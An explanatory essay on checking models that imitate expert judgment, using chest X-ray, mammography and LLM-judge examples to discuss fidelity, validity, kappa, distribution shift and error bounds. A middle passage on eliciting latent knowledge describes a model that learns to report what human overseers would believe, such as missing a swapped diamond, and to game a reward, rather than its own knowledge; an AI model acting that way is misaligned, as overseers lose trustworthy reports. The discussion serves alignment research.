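# Validating Models of Expert Judgment on Cases No Expert Has Labeled

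## What it means to check an imitated judgment

An imitation model is a computer model trained to give the judgment a human expert would give, such as a radiologist's diagnosis or a teacher's mark. Developers train it on cases that experts have already judged, and organisations then use it on cases no expert has looked at. They usually do this because expert time is scarce, which also makes the model hard to check, since asking an expert about every case would take as much expert time as not using the model.

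Suppose a hospital group's radiologists read 10,000 chest X-rays and mark each one normal or abnormal. Engineers train a model on those readings, and the group runs it on a million other X-rays that no radiologist will read. These million are unlabeled cases, meaning there is no expert verdict to compare with the model's.

Regulators have begun to allow something close to this. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The rest still go to at least one radiologist. Vara's products are already used for more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, but the company does not expect screening programmes to adopt reporting without a radiologist immediately. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting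 of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a human must still sign each report in the United Kingdom.

### Fidelity and validity

The million verdicts can be checked for fidelity and for validity. Fidelity is how often the model gives the verdict the expert would have given, and validity is how often a verdict is correct, whoever gives it. If M is the model's verdict on a case, E the expert's and T the truth, then fidelity is the probability that M = E, and the model's validity is the probability that M = T. The expert's validity is the probability that E = T, which is seldom 100%.

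Measuring fidelity requires an expert, while measuring validity requires a reference standard, meaning whatever the tester treats as the right answer. Fidelity and validity are easy to confuse in radiology because there is often no better source of truth than the X-ray. Developers then take the reference standard from clinical reports or the majority vote of a panel of readers, which *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes as typical. The "accuracy" reported from such a test may be only agreement with radiologists.

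*Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* (Gipson, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used a better reference, CT scans, which show the chest in far more detail than X-rays. The study covered injured patients at a Melbourne trauma centre who had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan, usually within a few hours. It compared both commercial software's readings of the X-rays and the radiologists' original reports with the CT reports. For pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung, we can reconstruct how the 1,400 cases divide from the published totals, though the counts could be off by one or two because the radiologists' totals include four X-rays that the software could not process.

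| | Software right (CT agrees) | Software wrong (CT disagrees) |
|---|---|---|
| **Software and radiologist agree** | 1,265 | 93 |
| **Software and radiologist disagree** | 29 | 13 |

The software and the radiologists agreed on 1,358 of the 1,400 cases, or 97%. The software was right on 1,294, or 92%. The gap matters because CT found a pneumothorax in only 171 of these patients, and the software and the radiologists both missed it in 93 of them. They made no other shared errors. In the bottom row, the software contradicted the radiologist in 42 cases and was right in 29 of them. A test of fidelity alone would count all 42 as errors by the software.

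The comparison is imperfect. The radiologists who hand-labeled the software's more than 500,000 training X-rays, three to an image, were not the ones who wrote the Melbourne reports. The CT reference standard is also a radiologist's report. And all the patients were X-rayed lying on their backs, so some of the 93 misses may reflect the limits of such images rather than carelessness. Those limits would still be a problem for an imitation model, because its training labels would also omit whatever the expert could not see in the image.

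*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a way to correct for the experts' mistakes. A tester who knows the human error rates can use a little matrix algebra to recover the model's true error rates from its agreement with the human labels. The correction assumes that human and model err independently among cases with the same true answer, but in the Melbourne data they did not. The radiologists missed about 67% of the pneumothoraces and the software missed about 61%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 41%, or 70 patients, but both missed 93. Shared errors, which are mistakes that several judges make on the same case, are common wherever the same cases are hard for everyone.

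Fidelity also can't be measured until someone specifies which expert the model should match. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined an LLM judge, a large language model that grades outputs in place of human raters, on 1,600 text summaries that two panels of people had also scored. The judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The crowdworkers were not scoring at random, and a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap.

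Even a label from a single named expert is somewhat ambiguous, because it may not record everything the expert saw. Radiologists tend to report findings that matter to the patient's immediate care, according to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, so a model trained on their reports learns to imitate what they report rather than everything they see. In Melbourne, the radiologists reported only 4 of the 37 partial lung collapses that CT revealed. Gipson and colleagues suspect that some radiologists noticed more of the collapses but left them out as unimportant in injured patients.

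### The held-out test

The standard check on a trained model is a held-out test. The engineers set aside, say, 1,000 of the 10,000 labeled X-rays, train the model on the other 9,000, and compare its verdicts on the 1,000 with the radiologists'. They do this because a model can partly memorise its training cases and would score better on them than on new ones. If the model and the radiologists agree on 900 of the 1,000, the estimated fidelity is 90%, plus or minus about two percentage points of sampling error.

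The 90% agreement on the held-out test describes X-rays like the 10,000 labeled ones. It carries over to the other million only if they are similar. Suppose that 80% of the labeled X-rays came from outpatients, on whom the model and the radiologist agree 95% of the time, and 20% came from the emergency department, where they agree 70% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If 60% of the million come from the emergency department, the same model's agreement with the radiologist falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. That means 200,000 disagreements instead of the 100,000 expected from the held-out test.

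This is distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of case in the labeled set and the kinds that come up in use. If only the mix of cases has changed, and the hospital knows the new mix, it can redo the calculation. That won't work for a kind of X-ray absent from the 10,000, or for a new machine whose images change the 95% and the 70% themselves.

Shifts of this size are common. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* reports that labeling software identified atelectasis, a loss of air from part of the lung, in 19.5% of the X-rays in one collection and 9.8% of those in another, from the US veterans' health system. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts X-rays without a radiologist. Specificity, the share of normal X-rays that the software correctly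 called normal, ranged from 28% to 100%. The reviewers attribute this range to the population tested, with pooled specificity near 100% in general screening and 70% among hospital patients. That contrast is uncertain because the studies tested different software and one of the general-population studies recorded only 47.9%. In a closer comparison from the same review, one research team's system had a specificity of 38.4% on one set of hospital X-rays and 70.8% on another. Tests on outside data have been rare. Gipson and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found them for only 6% of published algorithms.

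### Three kinds of unlabeled case

How much a held-out test is worth therefore depends on why the unlabeled cases have no label.

Sometimes cases go unlabeled only because labeling them costs too much. If the hospital group had drawn its 10,000 X-rays at random from the full 1,010,000, the remaining million would differ from them only by chance, and the held-out result would apply to both. Researchers who use LLM judges often sample this way. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, an expert labeled a stratified random sample of 320 responses (random draws within preset groups) and an LLM judge labeled the full set. The expert could have labeled any of the other responses, and only a response's group affected its chance of being picked.

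Other unlabeled cases differ in kind from the labeled ones, although an expert could still judge them. They may come from another hospital or a newer scanner. In Vara's unread mode, the software decides which mammograms look clearly normal, so the unread cases differ from the rest by design. The evidence can also come from a different way of using the software. Vara's published study of more than 460,000 women compared double reading by radiologists with and without the software's support. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, objected that this is a different mode of use from the certified one. Vara responds with a monitoring system that tracks hardware changes, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the figures move outside set limits. Such monitoring can reveal that something has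 shifted, but it does not provide an expert verdict on any particular unread mammogram. A radiologist would have to read the mammogram to provide one.

The hardest cases are those the experts cannot judge. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared software that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026). A radiologist can look for a cancer that is there today but has to wait to learn whether a five-year forecast was right. For other tasks, even waiting may not give an answer soon enough. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A lack of clear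 criteria is not enough to make a task hard to supervise, since people reliably recognise a bus in a picture even though they cannot easily spell out what makes it one. The paper's main example is judging whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. On such a task, expert approval does not establish that an answer is correct, and a model with perfect fidelity would reproduce the experts' flaws.

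Asking experts whether they feel confident, or checking whether they agree, is not enough to sort cases into these groups. The 93 patients in Melbourne looked like routine cases until the CT scan.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement flatters any model that works on lopsided data. Since most X-rays are normal, two readers who say "normal" nearly every time will agree often, whatever they have noticed. The usual correction is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

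κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance if each rater used each label equally often as before, but without regard to the case. In the example of the 1,000 held-out X-rays, the model and the radiologist agree on 90%. If each calls 90% of the X-rays normal, then by chance both would say "normal" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both "abnormal" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which means their agreement is 44% of the way from chance to perfect. A model that called every X-ray "normal" would also agree with the radiologist 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

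Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on how common each answer is. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this with two examiners who decided whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding by looking at their left eyes. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, and passed nearly all of them, which gave a kappa of 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. They consider the verbal labels for kappa values ("fair", "good") somewhat arbitrary, and they recommend also reporting other figures, such as agreement on each answer separately. For the 1,000 X-rays, that agreement is 94% for "normal" but only 50% for "abnormal".

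Even a high kappa against an expert measures only how closely a model matches the expert, not whether either is correct. In the Melbourne pneumothorax data, kappa between the software and the radiologists is about 0.67, calculated from the counts in the table. Against CT, kappa is 0.53 for the software and 0.44 for the radiologists.

### Four families of check

The existing labels are enough to calculate some bounds on a model's accuracy on the million cases, under assumptions about how those cases relate to the 10,000 labeled ones. Firmer conclusions require further evidence, which comes in four main forms.

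An expert-disagreement baseline compares the model's agreement with an expert to the agreement between two experts, and it tests only fidelity. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, for instance, the kappa between the LLM judge and the human annotator was 0.52 on one coding question, while the kappa between two human annotators was 0.54.

In a spot-check audit, experts review a sample of the cases the model has judged. The audit measures the model's fidelity to the experts on the cases where it is used, but it measures validity only to the extent that the experts are right. Nash and colleagues propose a spot-check audit for unread X-rays, because hospitals now rely on discrepancy audits, which can't continue once radiologists stop reading the X-rays.

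A consistency test checks whether judgments on related cases obey a rule that any correct judge would satisfy. The simplest rule is that the same case, submitted twice, should get the same verdict. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends such reruns for LLM judges. A contradiction proves, without an expert, that at least one verdict is invalid. Passing the test establishes neither validity nor fidelity, because a model that labels every case "normal" never produces a contradiction.

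Delayed ground truth is an outcome that later reveals whether a judgment was right, as the CT scans did in Melbourne. It tests validity directly but does not test fidelity, so it can be used on cases that the experts could not judge. Its usual defect is selective labels. For example, Gipson and colleagues could include only patients whom doctors had sent for a CT.

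## What can be inferred about unlabeled cases without new labels

Labels on some cases put only loose limits on a model's accuracy across all cases, unless the tester assumes something about the unlabeled ones. Suppose experts have labeled a share p of the cases, and the model's verdict matches the label on a share a of those. The model could be wrong on every unlabeled case or right on every one, so its overall accuracy lies between pa and pa + (1 − p).

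If experts have labeled 20% of the cases and the model matches 95% of their labels, its overall accuracy is at least 0.2 × 95% = 19% and at most 19% + 80% = 99%. The hospital group has labels for only 10,000 of its 1,010,000 X-rays. If the model agrees with the radiologists on 90% of those 10,000, its agreement on the full set could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%. The width of the range always equals the unlabeled share of the cases, so improving the model does not narrow it. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels, so the hospital's bounds apply to the model's fidelity to the radiologists, not its validity.

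Few people would believe either extreme, and mild assumptions rule out most of the range. In the 20% example, suppose the model's accuracy on the unlabeled cases is no higher than on the labeled ones and at most ten points lower. Overall accuracy then lies between 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% = 87% and 95%. The ten-point limit is a guess that the labeled data cannot confirm. Testers can avoid making this guess only if they drew the labeled cases at random.

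### Reweighting the labeled cases

When the labeled cases are not a random sample, testers often assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of cases changes between the labeled set and use but the right answer for any given case does not. The tester can then make the labeled set resemble the cases in use by counting some of its members more than others. A case with features x gets the weight

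w(x) = p_use(x) / p_labeled(x)

where p_use(x) is how common such cases are in use and p_labeled(x) is how common they are in the labeled set.

Of the 1,000 held-out X-rays, 800 came from outpatients and 200 from the emergency department, but where the model is used, 40% are outpatient X-rays and 60% are emergency ones. Each outpatient X-ray therefore gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each emergency X-ray gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The model agreed with the radiologists on 760 of the outpatient X-rays and 140 of the emergency ones, so the weighted agreement is (0.5 × 760 + 3 × 140) / 1,000 = 80%. Weighting each department's agreement rate by its share in use gives the same figure (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%). Weighting individual X-rays becomes useful when there are too many features to treat every combination as a separate group.

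Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on 200 X-rays. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many unweighted cases would be equally informative. Here it is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500, and the margin of error grows from about two percentage points to about four. If only 10 of the 1,000 X-rays had come from the emergency department, each would have a weight of 60, and the effective sample size would be about 28.

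Reweighting works only if every kind of case met in use also occurs among the labeled cases. If the labeled set has no emergency X-rays, for example, the formula divides by zero. For kinds of cases with no labels, the tester can only give worst-case bounds. Suppose that 10% of the X-rays in use come from a new scanner with no labeled images, and that reweighting gives 80% agreement on the other 90%. Overall agreement then lies between 72% and 82%.

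The department is also a crude description of an X-ray. If the emergency patients the model is used on are sicker than the 200 in the held-out set, these weights will not account for the difference, and the 80% figure will be wrong with nothing to reveal the error.

### What the unlabeled cases add

The unlabeled X-rays show how the mix has changed but not why, and what can be inferred from them depends on the reason. Under label shift, the alternative to covariate shift, a condition becomes more or less common but looks the same as before.

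Suppose a model calls an X-ray abnormal whenever it shows a shadow. Of 1,000 labeled X-rays, 200 are abnormal, and 180 of these show a shadow. The other 800 are normal, and 80 of these show one. The model is right on 180 + 720 = 900, or 90%. In use, 50% of the X-rays show a shadow, up from 26%. Under covariate shift, 180 of every 260 X-rays with a shadow are still abnormal, and 720 of every 740 without one are still normal, so the model is right on about 83%. Under label shift, illness has become more common, but the model is still right on 90% of both abnormal and normal X-rays, so its overall accuracy stays at 90%. The unlabeled X-rays fit both explanations equally well, but a few expert labels from the new setting would help tell them apart.

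Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even a tester who knows everything about the labeled cases, and everything about the new cases except their labels, cannot determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases without assuming something about how they differ from the labeled ones. The assumptions must be strong enough to establish how the right answer depends on the input in the new cases. Anyone who knew that could also build the best possible model, so measuring accuracy is in general as hard as solving the task.

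Estimates can still be accurate when the shift happens to suit the method. Garg and colleagues use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict. If the model is right on 90% of held-out labeled cases, the tester finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. The share of unlabeled cases above that level is the estimated accuracy in use. On most of their image and text benchmarks, the estimate was off by a few percentage points on average. But when the new photographs showed subtypes of a category that were absent from training, the average error of the better version of their method was between 7 and 18 points.

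Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that estimates of this sort usually err on the optimistic side, and by more as the true accuracy falls. They proposed a cautious bound instead. The tester trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the original model on the labeled cases and disagree with it as much as possible on the unlabeled ones. The critic stands in for the worst plausible truth, a rule that roughly fits the labels but makes the original model look bad in use. The bound is:

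error in use ≤ error on labeled cases + (critic's disagreement in use − critic's disagreement on labeled cases) + sampling term

Suppose the X-ray model is wrong on 10% of the 1,000 held-out cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of those cases and 25% of the million unlabeled ones. Adding the held-out error to the increase in disagreement gives 10% + (25% − 4%) = 31%. The sampling term at 95% confidence adds about 8 points, so the model's error in use is at most about 39%. This bound is much higher than the held-out error, but much more informative than the worst-case bound.

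In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on image benchmarks, the bound held almost every time. It assumes that the model's error rate rises no more than the critic's rate of disagreement with the model does between the labeled cases and the cases in use. This is plausible if a simple rule applied to features the model has already learned could give the right answers, but less so if experts rely on details the model never learned to extract.

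Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened the bound. The critic's two goals conflict on unlabeled cases that closely resemble labeled ones, because there it should both agree and disagree with the model. They train another classifier to tell labeled inputs from unlabeled ones, and give disagreement less weight where that classifier cannot tell them apart. This assumes that, on the overlapping cases, the model does no worse in use than it did on the labeled set. The working version also assumes that the right answer to a given input does not change. The general formula includes a penalty for any change, but computing it requires labels from the new setting.

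### Predicting the expert instead of the truth

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. They don't help with cases the expert would get wrong, where the model's validity depends on which rule it has learned.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to illustrate the problem. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. Its developers also train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two rules would fit those answers. The "direct translator" reports what the system's own calculations imply about the diamond. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the camera would say.

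The viewers were right about every training scene, so the two rules give identical answers on all of them, and the labels provide no basis for choosing between the rules. Their answers differ when a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The system's calculations may include the swap, but the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

Human mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose radiologists misread 3% of the labeled X-rays, and a model could read them all correctly from traces too faint for people to see. Reporting the correct readings would match 97% of the labels, while predicting what the radiologists wrote, including their mistakes, could match 100%. Training would favour predicting the radiologists' labels, and a held-out test against those labels would also rank a model that did so higher.

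Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally under all conditions will predict the engineer's verdict instead of giving its own best guess. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would miss subtler bugs later, a training method that doesn't favor one optimal model over another may still produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict.

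The second theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and it covers only methods that select models by their behaviour. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might do better, as might a training process that happens to favour honest answers.

Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) gives the optimist's case that answering honestly may be more natural for a model to learn than predicting people's answers, if there is a simple way to translate its internal picture of the world into words. His impression is that many of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this. But he worries that a system whose main task already involves predicting people can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, whereas honest answering may require new machinery. An imitation model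 is an extreme example, since predicting people is its whole task.

Better labels would help to separate the two rules. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the scene, so that the label reflects something a viewer would miss. Labeling chest X-rays from CT scans would have a similar effect, because it would penalise a model that only predicted the radiologist's reading of the X-ray. But Christiano and colleagues object that the model could instead learn to predict what a better-informed person would say, and would then still fail on anything that person doesn't understand. They raise a similar objection to labels from people assisted by AI.

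Changing the reward is not a more reliable fix. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding answers that are harder to predict or more sensitive to the system's internal state. A human simulator could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers a person would consider possible.

These are worst-case objections, since Christiano and colleagues reject any strategy for which they can construct a plausible failure, however unlikely. A hospital has a lower standard to meet, and CT labels would be a real improvement for it even if a sufficiently capable model could defeat them in theory.

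### Having people do the generalising

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes giving people more control over how a model generalizes. Suppose D is a set of cases with known answers, and D* is a different set without them. The usual approach is to train a network on D and apply it to D*, which leaves the network's own tendencies to determine how it generalizes. Christiano would instead have people study D and answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A model would learn to imitate those answers and then answer the rest of D*, so it would never face a kind of question missing from its training.

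This simple version fails if D is too large for anyone to study. The full proposal therefore searches for a text Z, containing background facts and advice, that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the text. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts the text would assign to the known answer y on case x. The sum is over all the cases in D. No person could make that many judgments, so the numbers come from models trained to imitate people's judgments.

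Beth Barnes gives a simpler account in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using photographs of dogs. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some of those in D* stand on grass. One candidate text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another as any picture with many white pixels in the lower half. Both fit D equally well, but people find the wolf-like description far more plausible, so the first term of the formula separates them and the second does not. People then use the wolf-like description to label a sample of D*, and a model imitates their labels.

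The proposal would be very hard to carry out, because searching through long texts is harder than ordinary training and much of what a vision network learns is hard to put into words. Christiano later wrote in the discussion below his post that a good enough Z might have to look much like the network's weights, and that the proposal might only restate the original problem. Christiano and colleagues add in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that the best description of the world might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case people could not use it to answer the questions they care about.

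The proposal also leaves rare failures undetected. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on the post, imagined a model that learns from N human answers, then faces 10N questions, and has a 1 in 10N chance of answering any given question disastrously. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through the N training questions without a disaster, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer in use. Christiano agreed that the method only bounds average quality and that rare failures would need a separate remedy.

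### When nobody can score the real task

Learning the prior relies on people giving good answers once they have the right background, but they may not do so on a hard-to-supervise task. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, examine this problem for AI systems that do AI safety research. Developers cannot reliably score such research, so they might train the system on an easier proxy task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new test that reveals whether another model is honest.

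A held-out test can measure how well the model predicts existing results, but not how well it designs new tests. Directly measuring how well skill at prediction transfers to design requires a way to score the designs. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the ordinary distribution shift between training and use, since developers can continue training on cases from use. That training still requires a trustworthy score for those cases.

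Researchers could validate a proxy by developing a theory of how models generalise that is good enough to predict transfer from the proxy to the real task. Or they could learn to score the real task itself, for instance by splitting it into parts that people find easier to judge. But some parts would still require difficult judgments, and existing methods for recombining the parts work poorly when the pieces of evidence share the same weaknesses.

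Suppose ten papers each conclude that an AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If instead all ten are wrong exactly when one shared assumption is false, the chance is 10%. A reviewer could check every paper carefully and still not notice the shared assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect individual errors to be harder to spot in AI-written research than in human work. Training a model to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Some mistakes may be unlike any that people make. Their example is an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The volume of research may also pressure reviewers to hurry, and some arguments may eventually be too hard for people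 to follow.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about part of this work. He thinks much AI safety research resembles normal empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, though some forms of it may be especially hard to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science owes much of its record to repeated testing, which has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. A mistaken safety verdict could also lead to a catastrophe before anyone could correct it.

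An optimist can answer that reviewers who know AI-written research contains errors they cannot find can give it less weight, which would slow their progress but make false confidence less likely. Researchers can also sometimes measure the transfer from proxy to real task by testing it on problems whose answers they have and the model does not, as Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose. Applying the result to unsolved problems would still require an assumption about how those differ from the solved ones.

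## Comparing the model with disagreement among experts

A model's 90% agreement with a radiologist on X-rays is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second radiologist would agree with the first. If the two radiologists agree on 98% of X-rays, the model matches the first less closely than a colleague does, but if they agree on 88%, it may match as closely. The rate at which experts agree with each other is called the expert-disagreement baseline, and researchers usually reason that a model that reaches it can stand in for one of the experts.

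That reasoning holds only for cases like those in the comparison, because the baseline depends on the mix of cases. Suppose two radiologists agree on 96% of outpatient X-rays and 85% of emergency ones, while the model agrees with a radiologist on 95% and 70%, as before. If 80% of the X-rays are from outpatients, the radiologists agree with each other on 94% and the model agrees with a radiologist on 90%. If 60% are from emergency patients, those rates fall to 89% and 80%, and the gap grows from about four points to about nine. A tester who moves to new cases therefore needs new labels from at least two experts.

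Replacing one expert with a model is also different from replacing all of them. If one of a hospital's ten radiologists overlooks a certain kind of rib fracture, the hospital misses about a tenth of those fractures. If a model that overlooks the same kind of fracture reads every X-ray, the hospital misses them all, even though the model agrees with the other radiologists as often as that one radiologist did.

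A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being more skilled than they are. Suppose each radiologist gives the usual verdict, normal or abnormal, on 85% of X-rays and departs from it independently at random on the rest. Two radiologists then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of X-rays. A model that always gives the usual verdict agrees with each radiologist on 85%. Its agreement rate is 10.5 points higher because it never departs from the usual verdict, but it is wrong whenever that verdict is wrong.

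### Thresholds from essay scoring

Long before LLM judges existed, exam companies had to decide when a machine could replace a human marker. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service set out a working standard in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. The standard relies on quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point difference in marks counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

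The standard requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.70 between machine and human, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers. If two markers reach 0.85 and the machine reaches 0.73, the machine passes the 0.70 threshold but falls too far below the humans. If the markers reach only 0.72 and the machine 0.65, the machine is close enough to the humans but too unreliable to use. The machine's average mark must also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, or within 0.10 for subgroups of candidates.

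The rule about averages matters because a judge can be biased in one direction and still agree with experts almost as often. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with human raters on whether 50 chatbot answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, and combining several judges did not correct the leniency.

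In the same study, the baseline depended heavily on which humans were compared. The study's author and one clinician agreed on 47 of the 50 answers, for a kappa of 0.88, but the two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 would fall well short of the first baseline but comfortably exceed the second.

### The alternative annotator test

Fixed thresholds do not account for the number of cases tested. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three annotators (people who label cases) and usually 50 to 100 cases.

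Suppose radiologists A, B and C and a model have labeled the same 100 X-rays. The tester first leaves out A. For each X-ray, the model's score is the share of the remaining radiologists whose label it matches, and A's score is the share that A matches. (For numerical ratings, the test uses the distance from the others' ratings instead.) The higher score earns a point, and a tie gives both a point. If the model does better on 8 X-rays, A on 14, and they tie on 78, the model has 86 points and A has 92.

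A is ahead, but A is also slow and expensive. The test therefore gives the model an allowance, ε, and asks whether A's lead is significantly smaller than that:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is A's average lead per case, s is the standard deviation of that lead across cases, and n is the number of cases. With ε = 0.2, t is (0.06 − 0.20) / (0.47 / 10), or about −3.0, and the p-value is about 0.002. The model "wins" against A, although A matched the others better. With ε = 0.1, the p-value is about 0.20 and the model does not win.

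The tester repeats the comparison for B and C. Each comparison is another chance for the model to win by luck, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. With three annotators, the limits for the smallest, middle and largest p-values are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The tester finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit and counts it and every smaller one as a win. If the three p-values are 0.002, 0.015 and 0.20, the model wins against two of the three radiologists. Its winning rate is 67%, and it needs at least 50% to pass.

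Calderon and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with six language models from 2024. Two of the models could not process images, so the two image tasks used only four. The table shows the results when the models received instructions but no worked examples.

| Dataset | What the annotators did | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Named the relation between two words | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
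| LGBTeen | Assessed emotional support from chatbots | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compared two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answered questions on climate articles | Trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Labeled sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rated summaries | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rated the quality of prompts | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
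| CEBaB-S | Gave star ratings to restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Scored features of skin lesions in images | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Described abstract shapes | Crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. Adding four worked examples to the prompt allowed two models to pass on SummEval, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any method the researchers tried. GPT-4o did not win against any expert in the MT-Bench test, even though it matched the majority verdict on 68% of comparisons, slightly more than the 66% on which two experts agreed. A tester comparing those two percentages might have approved it.

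A model can also pass overall and still fail on parts of the task. In the skin-lesion data, every model passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion had an irregular border. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites a similar finding by Chang and colleagues, that a judge can pass an overall agreement check while claims about single dimensions fail. A hospital that cares about border irregularity has to test the model on that feature separately.

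The result depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues found that almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves the most money. These values give the model the most leeway on work that requires the most expertise, where mistakes may also be the most serious. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the researcher can justify them, for example by how serious mistakes would be.

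They also expect models to fail when the annotators are inconsistent, because the comparisons are noisier. But noise averages out over enough cases. If three annotators and a model all label 100 X-rays by tossing coins, A's expected lead is zero, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and t with ε = 0.2 is about −4, so the model would nearly always pass. In the real data, two models passed on WAX, where pairs of annotators agreed only 33% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model's labels are good unless the annotators' labels are good too.

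Lopsided labels cause another problem. Experts gave 89% of the summaries in SummEval the top mark for factual consistency, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving every summary that mark would pass their test. They suggest weighting cases so that rare labels count as much as common ones. When there is only one expert, they suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the model matches the expert better than the non-experts do. But if the non-experts are chosen carelessly, almost any model would look good.

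### Testing for equivalence

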